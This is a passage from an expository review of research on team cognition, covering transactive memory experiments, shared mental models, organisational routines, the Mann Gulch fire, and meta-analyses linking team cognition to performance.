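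Other results support this reading. Couples agreed on which partner knew more in an average of 5.5 of the seven areas, compared with 4.0 for pairs of strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. Assigning topics did not affect how well couples did the jigsaw, so the instructions had not simply upset or distracted them.

However, partners seem to have had more items in common than strangers did, when they should have had fewer if they had silently divided the topics between them. Individual partners recalled 18.9 items on average and individual strangers 16.3, which implies that both members remembered about 6.4 of the same items in a couple and 5.0 in a pair of strangers. The couples did better because each person remembered more. Wegner and colleagues concluded that assigning topics affected individual memory and did not change how the two memories fitted together.

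The clearest loss was on topics that people already considered their own and that the researchers had also assigned to them. Partners recalled 17% of these items and strangers 28%. This is also awkward for the idea that two schemes were in conflict, because partners should then have had most trouble where the schemes disagreed, such as when a person who usually left history to her partner was told to learn it. Wegner and colleagues suggest that drawing attention to an automatic habit can spoil it, as analysing a tennis stroke can. They had not predicted this finding, and it rests on data from only 21 couples, so it may be due to chance.

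A more basic limit is that the partners in this experiment never asked each other for anything. They were separated, and the researchers added up what each had written. The experiment is therefore evidence about how couples take in information, but not about whether one partner can find and use what the other knows.

Andrea Hollingshead's 1998 experiments came closer to testing this, because her pairs, both couples and strangers, worked together. Couples did better than strangers on general knowledge questions, and they also remembered lists of words better when pairs could not talk while learning them. When pairs could talk during learning, strangers did better. Talking lets strangers agree on who will learn what, so they can divide the work without years of acquaintance. For couples, discussion may have disturbed an arrangement that worked better unspoken, as the assigned topics seem to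 have done in Texas.

Together, the two sets of results suggest that a shared history helps most when a team has no chance to plan. A surgical team that has worked together for years should have its clearest advantage in a sudden emergency. Given ten minutes to discuss who will do what, a team of strangers might close much of the gap. Neither experiment tested these predictions, though, and memorising word lists is very different from performing surgery.

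### Building radios

Couples differ from strangers in affection and habit as well as in what they know about each other. To isolate the effect of a shared directory, researchers needed to create one among strangers.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, training some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in groups stayed with the same colleagues, while those who had trained alone went into new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

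Training together may also help because people like each other more, try harder or find it easier to talk. Liang and colleagues videotaped the groups and looked for signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the procedure, working together smoothly and trusting what the others said about radios. They concluded that these signs mostly explained the benefit of group training. But they did not control how much each group trusted or specialised. A group that was good at building radios for some other reason might also have looked smooth and trusting on tape.

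In 2000, Moreland and Myaskovsky tested the main alternative explanation, that group training helps by improving communication rather than by teaching people who is good at what. They added a third condition, in which people trained alone and then received written information about one another's skills. If the benefit came from practice in talking to one another, these groups should have done worse than those that had trained together. They did about as well, and better than groups whose members had trained alone and received no such information.

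This is stronger evidence than the couples experiment, because the researchers changed the directory without changing the members' shared experience. An organisation that can't train a team together may therefore get much of the benefit by telling members accurately what each of them does well.

The radio studies involve only mild specialisation. Every member had learned to build the whole radio, so colleagues differed mainly in which parts they remembered or performed best. If one forgot where a component went, another could probably tell her, and she would understand the answer. By contrast, a junior doctor may consult the right kidney specialist and still be unable to judge the advice or apply it to an unusual patient.

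### Wrong entries and lost members

A mistaken belief about what a teammate knows may harm a team more than a message sent to the wrong person. *Slippage in the System* (Pearsall, Ellis and Bell, 2008) studied 69 teams of four students, who defended a region against enemy forces in a computer simulation. Each student controlled particular vehicles and knew about particular kinds of enemy. The study examined what happened when students misdescribed their own expertise or passed information to a teammate who had no use for it.

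Teams whose members more often misdescribed their own expertise performed worse, with a correlation of −0.37, which accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance between teams. Passing information to the wrong person was almost unrelated to performance (−0.05). Students asked the wrong person for information so rarely that Pearsall and colleagues could not test the effect.

One explanation is that a misdirected message wastes one piece of information, while a false belief about a teammate can misdirect every later message on that subject. In support of this, false descriptions were correlated with a less accurate picture of everyone's roles, and the accuracy of that picture accounted for most of the link between false descriptions and performance. But these are correlations, and teams that were confused about the task from the start might have both described their roles badly and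 played badly.

An entry can also become outdated. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others in which groups developed a transactive memory system for an assembly task and then exchanged one member for a newcomer. The groups tended to keep using their old arrangement, and their performance suffered. The problem was mostly how members passed and requested information, rather than gaps in what the group knew.

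When the researchers coached such groups to pause and think about what their members now knew, the harm disappeared, and the groups even did better than those whose membership had not changed. The navigation crew that lost its gyrocompass reorganised without pausing, but in the assembly task it helped to pause. The result also suggests that stable teams might benefit from reviewing who knows what before they have to.

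Updating the directory does not recover knowledge that only the departing member had. In the invented example above, the perfectly allocated team loses 20 of its 60 facts when one member leaves. The team that stored facts at random loses only about 9, because the remaining members happen to know many of the facts that the departing member knew. The perfectly allocated team still holds more, 40 facts against about 33, but the 20 it lost may be everything it knew about tax.

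The three could protect themselves by remembering only 30 facts, with two people knowing each one. Any one of them could then leave without the team losing a fact, but the team would know only half as many facts. Overlap is practical for Hutchins's navigation crews because they use the same knowledge for one fix after another, whereas a hospital can't train every kidney specialist as a cardiologist too.

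Wegner and colleagues describe the same loss at the end of a relationship. Each person loses what the other knew and has to become the expert on everything the other used to handle. Both are likely to miss new information on those subjects for a while, because they are not used to looking out for it. A new partner may bring a division of labour that conflicts with the old habits. Wegner and colleagues extrapolated these effects from their theory, and their experiment did not follow any couple through a separation.

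Anderson and Lewis (2005), in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, built a mathematical model of how such losses accumulate in a working group. In the model, members learn by doing, individually and together, while turnover removes knowledge from the group. Knowledge can also go out of date, and members can specialise too far. A model like this can show how these forces might interact over time, but not how strong they are in a real company.

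All of these failures can happen even when people want to help. When they don't, a colleague who knows exactly whom to ask may still get no answer. Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak, cited by Lewis and Herndon, argue that experts whose goals conflict may keep useful knowledge to themselves. Their study of security professionals suggested that rules about who owns information, and how others may pass it on, can make people more willing to share.

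### Whether everyone needs the same directory

Studies of working groups give a less tidy picture than Wegner's theory, which seems to suggest that the ideal team has one directory that every member shares. Ross (2011), in *A Social Relations Analysis of Transactive Memory in Groups*, examined 132 groups of engineering students in two samples, and seven project groups of working engineers. She asked members who was expert and whom they went to for knowledge. If a group has a clear shared directory, its members should mostly name the same people.

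Ross found some agreement of this kind in groups whose members had spent more time together. But the bigger pattern was that some people asked everybody and others asked nobody. Members also relied on particular relationships. An engineer might take her software questions to a colleague she had worked with before, even if the rest of the group would ask someone else. Groups that performed better were more likely to exchange knowledge through such relationships.

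This does not show that shared directories are useless. The engineer may ask her friend because he explains things in a way she can follow, which helps her learn even if someone else knows more. Or groups that were already doing well may have had more time and goodwill to form close working relationships.

Some groups seem to manage with very little shared knowledge of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon point to research on emergency response groups, which coordinated and performed well without the usual features of a developed transactive memory system. Their members come and go, and their goals change or conflict, so a fixed record of who knows what would soon be wrong.

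A group can also leave the directory mostly to one person. *The Catalyst Effect*, a laboratory experiment on team decisions with a sample of 112, compared teams in which one central member knew who knew what with teams in which all members shared that knowledge equally. It predicted that the central member could prompt others to exchange and combine information, and that this would matter most when the way facts were spread among members made them hard to combine. The results fitted the prediction. The better arrangement depended on how the task information was distributed, and part of the effect came from how teams retrieved and discussed what they knew.

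Suppose the pharmacist has a patient's drug history, the laboratory has her test results, and only a nurse knows her recent symptoms. If each of them knows a little about what the others have, each may assume that someone else will put the information together. A ward manager who knows where all three pieces are is more likely to notice that they belong together. The manager would help less if each person were making a separate decision and already had all the information needed for it.

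However, concentrating the directory in one person makes the team more dependent on that person. If only the ward manager knows whom to ask, the pharmacist, laboratory staff and nurse still have all the facts when she is away, but they may not know that the others need them.

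## Shared routines and mutual anticipation

Someone with a good directory knows whom to ask but still has to ask and wait for the answer. Fast work often leaves no time for that. A surgeon about to close off a blood vessel can hold out a hand without looking up, because the scrub nurse, who looks after the instruments, already has the clamp ready. Although the nurse has not learned surgery, she knows the order of the operation well enough to predict what the surgeon will want next, so they need to exchange almost no information.

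Anticipating a teammate's needs can save a lot of time, but only if the predictions are good. Suppose a nurse hands a surgeon 200 instruments during an operation, and asking for each one takes three seconds, or ten minutes in total. If the nurse guesses instead, a right guess takes no extra time, and a wrong one adds eight seconds, five to put the instrument back and three for the surgeon to ask. If she is right 90% of the time, her 20 wrong guesses add 160 seconds, which is less than three minutes. If she is right less than 62.5% of the time, it is faster for the surgeon to ask every time. A team that is used to anticipating can therefore become slower than a team of strangers when its work stops being predictable.

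### Coordination on a flight deck

On an aircraft carrier, jets take off and land on a short, crowded deck at sea, and a wrong guess can kill someone. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) noted that earlier research on large organisations doing hazardous, tightly timed work had generally concluded that most of them would eventually fail spectacularly. Carriers interested Rochlin and colleagues because they seemed to be an exception. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers expected the crew to follow the rules strictly, with a constant series of formal orders, but were surprised by how flexible the daily work was.

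Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain how an aircraft carrier's crew stays reliable. The carrier was a large organisation for any one person to keep track of. According to Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*, its commander was responsible for about 6,000 people, in jobs ranging from handling munitions to baking bread.

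Weick and Roberts describe coordination with three terms. A "contribution" is what one person does. "Representation" is that person's understanding that the system consists of their own and other people's connected actions. "Subordination" is fitting one's actions to what the joint task seems to need.

Suppose a tractor driver has orders to tow a parked jet across the deck. Towing the jet is his contribution. His representation of the whole is his knowledge that another aircraft is about to land and that the deck crew must clear the landing area first. He therefore subordinates his own job to the landing. He stops short and waits without being told to by radio, even though this makes him late. A driver with the same orders and skill who thought only about his own jet might have blocked the landing.

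Weick and Roberts use "collective mind" to mean "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". The phrase describes how people act together and does not require the crew to have a consciousness of its own. They took the idea of heed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom acting heedfully meant acting attentively, carefully and critically. Ryle contrasted this with habit, which repeats the previous action without taking account of how it went. The tractor driver is coordinating by habit if he stops at the same painted line every day, and heedfully if he stops further back today because the wind has changed and the pilots are landing less accurately.

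Heed does not depend on how long a crew has been together. Weick and Roberts distinguish a well-developed group from a heedful one, so an experienced crew can become careless and a new one can pay close attention. They argue that errors fall as heed increases, which is plausible, but heed is hard to measure independently. If observers judge a crew heedful partly because it has few accidents, its accident record cannot disprove the claim. In a fair test, observers would have to rate crews first and then count their later errors.

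Weick and Roberts also found that the people on carriers who avoided accidents had their own rule, which Weick later quoted as "never get into anything without making sure you have a way out". The rule requires people to keep checking whether the current plan could still go wrong, whereas a routine specifies an action.

### Measuring whether partners see the task alike

The tractor driver's picture of the deck is useful only if it resembles his coworkers' picture. Researchers call team members' shared understanding of the task and of each other's roles a team mental model. In the theory Lim and Klein (2006) report, members with similar models can predict one another's responses when they have little time and few chances to talk.

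A team mental model requires people to know some of the same things, such as what happens next and who will do it, whereas a directory is most useful when they know different things. A surgical team needs both, because the nurse and the anaesthetist have separate skills but should agree about which part of the operation is the most dangerous.

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, measured this agreement in 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions together in a computer combat flight simulation. Each student separately rated how closely the elements of the work were related, two at a time. One set of ratings covered the task, meaning the flying and fighting, and another covered the team, meaning how the partners worked together.

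The method uses many small judgements because people find it hard to describe their own understanding. Eight elements, for example, give 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs to rate. One student might rate speed and altitude as closely connected, while another might treat them as separate. The researchers used a network-based algorithm to turn each student's ratings into a structure and measure how closely the two partners' structures matched.

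Pairs with better-matched models, whether of the task or of the team, went on to work together better and perform better. Agreement seemed to help because it led to better coordination during the flight. Once Mathieu and colleagues had allowed for coordination, they found no further benefit, though with only 56 pairs they could easily have missed a small one.

The experimenters did not assign anyone a matching or mismatched model, so the result is a correlation. Two quick learners would probably understand the game well and so give similar ratings, and they would also fly well. The measure also compares the partners with each other, so two people who share the same mistaken view would still count as similar.

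### A routine learned from cards

People can at least partly describe their shared picture of a task, but much of what a practised team does is harder to put into words. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied routines, by which they mean sequences in which one person's action triggers another's. They credit routines with much of the speed and reliability of organisations. In their view, people store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, the fairly automatic memory for how to do something, such as riding a bicycle.

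To watch routines form, the researchers had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly. The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the table, some face down. The pair has to get the red two onto a marked spot called the target. On each turn, a player can swap the card in hand for one on the table, or pass. One player may swap with the card on the target only if the two cards are the same colour, and the other player only if they have the same number.

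If the black four is on the target, neither player can put the red two there directly. The number player can replace the black four with the red four, which the colour player then replaces with the red two. Or the colour player can put down the black two, which the number player then replaces with the red two. Both routes work, but the players have to choose the same one, and some versions of the game forbid talking. Egidi (1994), who repeated the experiment, describes in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* how each player has to both discover what to aim for and fit it to the partner's moves.

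The pairs in the original experiment developed interlocking patterns of play that had the main characteristics of organisational routines. Cohen and Bacdayan argue from the players' behaviour that each person had stored a part as procedural memory. Neither player needs to remember the whole routine. When the number player puts down the red four, seeing it prompts the colour player to respond with the red two. A new partner who knew the rules perfectly would not have this habit, and the experienced player might be unable to explain it.

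The same memory can also keep a team on a poor route. In a later experiment with this game, two groups of players trained on deals that favoured a different one of the two routes for each group. When both groups then played identical deals, each still tended to use the route it had learned. Cohen and Bacdayan had warned that routines can sometimes be seriously worse than the alternatives.

Routines are only one kind of memory that a working group uses. In *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines*, Miller, Choi and Pentland (2012) built a computer model that separates procedural memory, declarative memory (memory for facts) and transactive memory. The nurse's practised handover is procedural, and it doesn't help if the clamp is missing. She then needs to know which other instrument would work, which is declarative, or who can find another clamp, which is transactive.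 A team that has had no disruptions for years may have excellent routines but little idea of what to do when it can't use them.

### Skill that stays at the hospital

If some of a team's skill consists of habits that fit particular colleagues, people should lose some of that skill when they work elsewhere. Cardiac surgeons are a good test because many operate at more than one hospital in the same year. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) examined how patients' death rates related to the number of operations their surgeon had done at the same hospital and at others.

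Huckman and Pisano found that patients did better when their surgeon operated more often at the same hospital, but the surgeon's operations elsewhere brought no statistically significant improvement. If a surgeon does 90 operations a year at one hospital and 30 at another, these results suggest that patients at the second hospital benefit mainly from the 30 she does there. If practice improved only her own skill and judgement, patients at both hospitals would benefit from all 120.

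Experience at other hospitals may still have an effect too small for the study to detect. The study also does not establish what the surgeon learns at each hospital, which might be the habits of the nurses and anaesthetists, where the equipment is, or how the intensive care unit treats patients after surgery. The 2006 version of the study adds preliminary evidence that the cause may be the surgeon's familiarity with "the assets of a given organization" (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009), which include more than the team in the operating theatre.

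Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) measured how long joint replacements took at a teaching hospital. They separated three kinds of experience: that of the individuals, that of the hospital as a whole, and that of the team members working with one another. Teams whose members had worked together more finished sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the other two kinds.

Time is a narrower measure than patient survival, since a team can be faster without being safer. Hospitals may also keep people together because they already work well, so some of the apparent benefit of familiarity may come from who was chosen. The experiments in which strangers assembled radios are stronger on this point because the researchers decided who trained together.

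Mixed teams of specialists may gain the most from staying together. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015) describes such teams as notorious for failing to get things done, because new members do not understand when and how to communicate, and some groups never learn. Teams that learn this on one project can use it on the next. But Skilton summarises several studies in which project teams with more shared experience performed worse. This may be because repeating nearly the same work helps in a hip replacement, while a new project may need ideas that old colleagues no longer give each other.

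### Knowledge in heads or interaction between people

Researchers who study mental models look for team cognition in what the members know. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues disagree with this approach in *Interactive team cognition*. They claim that team cognition is an activity and not a property or product of the team, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a later article by proponents of the theory, says more directly that team cognition resides in the team's interactions.

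The two views lead to different measurements. The students in the flight simulation could fill in their ratings alone, and a researcher could compare the ratings without watching them fly. On Cooke's view, this method misses the team's cognition. A researcher should instead record what the crew says and does, such as how long news of a changed target takes to reach the person who must act on it, and what happens when a radio channel fails. Two crews with identical ratings could differ greatly on these measures.

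Mathieu and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Matching knowledge predicted performance, which suggests that what individual members know matters, but its benefit came through the way the pairs worked together, as Cooke would expect. The radio experiments are harder to reconcile with the interactive view, because written notes on one another's skills worked about as well as training together. But assembling a radio is slow and allows for mistakes, so written notes would probably be less useful to a crew landing jets.

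Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "cognition", which no experiment can settle, but the practical part can be tested. If crews only need matching knowledge, an airline can train its pilots to the same standard and pair them freely. If a crew's skill also depends on its particular pattern of interaction, pilots need time with one another, or training in how to adapt to unfamiliar partners.

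### Routines that outlast their conditions

In a 1990 paper on the dangers of habit in task groups, Connie Gersick and Richard Hackman defined a habitual routine as a response that a group repeats in a certain kind of situation without choosing it over the alternatives. Such routines save time and spare the group an argument about how to do familiar work, but they also keep the group from checking whether the situation has changed.

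Their main example was Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed after taking off from Washington in a snowstorm in 1982. During the checks before take-off, one pilot read out the item for the engine anti-ice system, and the other replied that it was off. That is the normal answer in warm weather, which the crew were more used to flying in. In the snow, ice blocked a sensor, and the instruments showed more power than the engines were producing. The pilots had carried out the checklist, with each line prompting its usual reply, much as one card prompts the next in Cohen and Bacdayan's game.

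A second pilot should be able to interrupt a routine that has gone wrong, but must do so clearly. Linguists who analysed the cockpit conversations from this crash and from the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife found that both copilots had softened their suggestions, for example by phrasing them as questions. According to a summary of the findings quoted in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, junior crew members hedged more than captains did, and others in the cockpit were less likely to follow up a hedged point.

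### Mann Gulch

At other times the routine and the roles behind it break down altogether. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch, Montana. A ranger, Jim Harrison, joined them. Less than two hours later the fire caught the crew, and 13 of the 16 died. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) reanalysed the disaster using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

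The crew all expected what smokejumpers called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten the next morning, and this shared mental model was wrong. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, became uneasy about the forest near the landing site and told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the others across the gulch towards the river. Dodge and Harrison ate a quick meal before Dodge took the lead again. He then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch only 200 yards ahead.

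Dodge turned the men round and led them up a steep, grassy slope. The fire was soon moving at 610 feet a minute. Dodge shouted at the crew to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody did, but Dodge lay down in the ashes himself and lived. Two others, Sallee and Rumsey, reached safety through a gap in the ridge.

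Weick argues that the crew had stopped being a crew by the time Dodge gave this order. Normally the foreman leads and chooses the route, while the second in command walks at the back, repeats the orders and makes sure everyone has understood them. With Hellman in front, nobody was doing his usual job and the line stretched out. The order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters. They had also talked very little since boarding the plane, and many barely knew Dodge. His next order made sense only to someone who trusted him or could work out for himself what the fire was for.

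Only one man in the crew therefore had the knowledge that could have saved it, and he had seconds to pass it on. Weick suggests that teams can protect themselves with what he calls a virtual role system, in which each member can imagine the other roles and take over any that falls vacant. This resembles the overlap between jobs in ship navigation teams, though the crew that lost its gyrocompass had longer to reorganise than the smokejumpers did.

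Weick's account is persuasive about how quickly an organisation can break down, but it rests on thin evidence about what the men were thinking. Maclean began collecting documents roughly 27 years after the fire. Dodge had died long before, and a member of the official inquiry had persuaded the other two survivors, Sallee and Rumsey, to change their testimony about the timing. When the two returned to the gulch in 1978, they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what came after. Weick points out that Sallee and Rumsey stayed together and lived, but Dodge survived alone, so we cannot conclude from three survivors that having a partner made the difference.

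A simpler explanation for the refusal is that the tactic was unfamiliar. There is no evidence that even Dodge had heard of an escape fire before he lit one, and a close-knit crew might also have run from a man who was setting fire to the grass in front of them. Firefighters have since added the tactic to their training, so a foreman who lights an escape fire today has much less to explain.

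## How much team cognition adds to performance

To find out how much shared knowledge matters beyond a single case like Mann Gulch, researchers measure it in many teams and check whether the teams with more of it perform better. They use "team cognition" to cover both team mental models and transactive memory systems.

### Asking a team about itself

Researchers who train people to build radios can film them and test what each one remembers. This is much harder with consultants or software engineers, because every team does different work. *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (Lewis, 2003) offers a questionnaire that suits almost any team. Members rate 15 statements on a five-point scale, with five statements each on specialisation (whether members have different expertise that the work needs), credibility (whether they trust and rely on what the others know) and coordination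 (whether the work goes smoothly and without confusion).

Lewis tested the scale on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. According to a summary from UC San Diego, each part of the scale has a reliability above .80, meaning that people answered related statements consistently.

The three subjects are the signs of transactive memory that Liang and colleagues looked for on their videotapes. A high score across all three is therefore indirect evidence of a transactive memory system. Lewis and Herndon warn that researchers often misread the scores by treating the signs as parts of the system itself, or by interpreting one of them alone. For example, a call centre team that works from a script may coordinate well even though everyone knows the same things.

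Members can report that they trust a colleague's knowledge, but their answers don't show whether that trust is justified. The three people at the charity would all rate Tom as highly credible on tax, even though his knowledge is outdated. Members who fill in the questionnaire after a project may also remember the work as smoother than it was if they know it went well.

Austin (2003) came closer to measuring the directory itself. In established groups at a clothing and sporting goods company, the study measured how much each group knew, how specialised its members were, how far they agreed about who knew what, and whether they were right. For mental models, researchers can use the paired ratings that Mathieu and colleagues collected from their student pilots. In a meta-analysis of shared mental models, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) found that every method of measurement predicted performance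 to some degree, but only methods that capture how people organise their knowledge predicted how well teams worked together.

### Three analyses of overlapping studies

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), the first large meta-analysis of team cognition, combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Team cognition correlated with performance at .38. The correlation was higher for transactive memory (.44) than for mental models (.32).

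Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated the analysis in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017), by which time the literature had nearly doubled. They put the overall correlation at .35. The order had reversed, with mental models now at .39 and transactive memory at .29. They suggest that modern teams are more specialised and dispersed, so members have a greater need for a common understanding of the task.

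A less interesting explanation is that the early estimate for transactive memory was too high. The older analysis had 1,510 teams with an average of .44, and the update had 3,766 with an average of .29. If the update kept all the older teams, the 2,256 new ones must have averaged about

(3,766 × .29 − 1,510 × .44) ÷ 2,256 = .19.

This is less than half the original figure. Early findings in a new field often shrink, because striking results are easier to publish. But the update reports 4,943 teams in its text and 7,775 in its table for performance, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

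Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, again found a correlation of .35, from 107 studies and 7,778 teams. Their database is nearly the same as the one behind the 2017 figure, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The new analysis was meant to find out when the correlation is stronger or weaker. It ranged from .22 in teams whose members worked at different times to .42 in teams that were mixed in characteristics such as sex, age and race, but these figures are based on only six and eight studies, respectively.

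Niler and colleagues found that team cognition correlated more strongly with performance in teams working in one place (.35) than in teams spread over several places (.27), though only three studies covered dispersed teams. They had predicted the opposite because they expected team cognition to matter most when a team has little else to hold it together, and members of dispersed teams can't see what the others are doing.

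One explanation from Niler and colleagues is that dispersed teams rely on message logs and shared documents for some of what members of other teams know themselves. Hospital staff on different shifts, they add, use patient records and whiteboards in the same way. If so, the result fits Hutchins's account of the cockpit, and a questionnaire about what members think of one another will miss part of how such a team thinks. They also suggest that teams who have to be in the same place, such as surgical and military teams, may do work that depends more on anticipating one another.

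### What .35 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. The square of 0.35 is about 0.12, so team cognition accounts for about 12% of the variation in performance between teams. This does not mean that it improves a team's performance by 12%.

Suppose repair crews average 60 minutes per job, with a standard deviation of ten minutes, so about two thirds of crews take between 50 and 70 minutes. A crew whose team cognition is one standard deviation above average would finish 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 minutes sooner than the average crew. If team cognition and speed both follow a bell curve, about 61% of crews in the top half for team cognition would also be in the top half for speed, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

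Even .35 is an adjusted figure. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues observed a correlation of .30, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. Unreliable measures make a real relationship look weaker, so the researchers divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were .86, the result would be .30 ÷ .86 = .35. The adjustment makes sense for a scientist who wants to know how closely cognition and performance are related, but a manager who hopes to predict performance from a questionnaire has to use the unadjusted figure.

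Some of the 12% may also be due to other factors, because teams with good team cognition tend to be close-knit and to plan and coordinate well, and these qualities also go with better performance. In the 2017 analysis, these other qualities alone accounted for 11.7% of the variation in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 16.7%, a gain of five percentage points. The gain in 2010 was 6.8 points. These gains could be too low, because team cognition may help by improving coordination, as it seemed to among Mathieu's student pilots. Part of its benefit would then be counted as an effect of coordination.

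### Whether the link is causal

Niler and colleagues leave open whether team cognition improves performance or whether teams that perform well go on to develop better team cognition. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation between team cognition and performance was .44 when somebody rated the team's performance and .31 when researchers used an objective measure such as the number of targets destroyed. Supervisors may give high ratings to teams that look well organised, which would inflate the .44. But an objective measure such as sales also reflects luck and the state of the economy, which would lower the correlation even if the ratings were fair.

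Asking members for their perceptions may inflate the figure in a similar way. Among studies that did this, Niler and colleagues found correlations of .35 and .50 in two groups of teams with different authority structures, compared with .22 and .26 in studies that mapped how members organised their knowledge. Zhou and Pazos (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives of Transactive Memory Systems*, found that transactive memory was more closely linked to members' feelings than to their performance, so part of a high score may come from people who like their team and speak well of it. But they also found that how transactive memory was measured made no difference to its link with outcomes, which counts against this explanation.

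If outside factors produced most of the correlation, it should be weaker in experiments, where researchers control more of them. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation with performance was almost the same in experiments (.35) as in other studies (.36). Only the correlation between transactive memory and how teams worked together was clearly weaker in experiments, at .49 compared with .78 elsewhere. In a later summary, Niler and colleagues describe the link with performance as stronger outside experiments, which does not match the 2010 figures.

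This is only mildly reassuring, because an experimenter may randomly choose which teams get extra training but only measure how well their members' mental models match. The correlation between matching models and performance could then still have other explanations. The radio experiments are better evidence of causation because the researchers supplied the directory themselves.

### Teams of specialists

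Niler and colleagues found no support for their prediction that team cognition is more strongly related to performance in teams with mixed professional backgrounds or roles. A cardiologist and a kidney specialist, for example, should need a good directory of who knows what more than two cardiologists do. The correlation was .29 in 19 studies of mixed teams and .36 in seven studies of teams with similar backgrounds or roles, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two kinds of team differ. Some of the mixed teams were only mildly specialised, such as students who took different roles in a business simulation.

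Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues combined 76 studies in *Transactive memory systems in context* (2019) and found that teams whose members brought more varied information tended to have weaker transactive memory systems. The teams with the most to gain from knowing who knows what may therefore find it hardest to learn. Teams with able members and effective leaders tended to have stronger systems. Transactive memory was also more strongly linked to performance in countries where people accept large differences in power and feel strong loyalty to their own groups.

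Transactive memory had its lowest correlation with performance, .30, in teams that make decisions, such as management teams. The correlation was .47 in teams that carry out physical or fast-moving tasks and .54 in project teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected transactive memory to matter most in decision-making teams, because their main job is to bring together what members know. Only six studies covered these teams, so this may be a chance result. Another possible explanation is that knowing whom to ask is of limited use in a hidden profile, a decision whose best answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone.

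### A general ability of groups

All these studies measure what members know or believe. Another approach is to give a group many different tasks and see whether it does consistently well, as psychologists do with individuals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to general intelligence.

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported two studies of 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five to solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. A single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores among the 40 groups in the first study and 44% among the 152 in the second. It also predicted how well groups did on a further task, which was playing draughts against a computer in the first study and designing a building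 in the second.

The more striking claim was that a group's performance was only weakly related to its members' intelligence. The factor correlated at .15 with the members' average intelligence and .19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (.26), and worse when a few people did most of the talking (−.41).

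Two critiques followed in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and argued that the supposed general factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that groups who barely try will do badly at everything, which can make it look as if there is a general ability when there isn't. For example, if 40 groups had unrelated scores on different tasks, except that five bored groups scored near zero on every task, those five would make the scores correlate across the whole sample.

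Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Woolley's. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, and neither the number of women nor how people took turns speaking had the effect that Woolley's results predicted. The sample was small for this purpose, though, because each group provides only one group score.

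Christoph Riedl and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that the way a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' individual skill did. Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both this paper and the original study, so it is not an independent replication. But it uses far more data than either side had in 2017, which makes it hard to dismiss the factor as a quirk of the first 192 groups.

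The importance of individual intelligence is less certain. If the people in a study are all about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain much of the difference between their groups, even if it matters a lot elsewhere. An organisation deciding whether to recruit more able people or improve its meetings should therefore be wary of relying on any single figure from this dispute.

### Compared with the best individual

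Research on team cognition and on collective intelligence mainly compares teams with other teams, so it doesn't show whether a team does better than one capable person. Subtracting 20 points from every team's performance score would leave the correlation with team cognition at .35, even if every team then scored below its best member working alone.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues used a code-breaking puzzle to make the missing comparison. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the solver tries to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right.

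The choice of sum makes a large difference to how much the solver learns. Adding all ten letters always gives 45, the sum of the digits 0 to 9, so if the answer is HC, then H is 4 and C is 5. The solver can next ask for C + C, which is 10, and learn the letters for 1 and 0. These two trials identify four letters, whereas someone who began with A + B might have learned very little.

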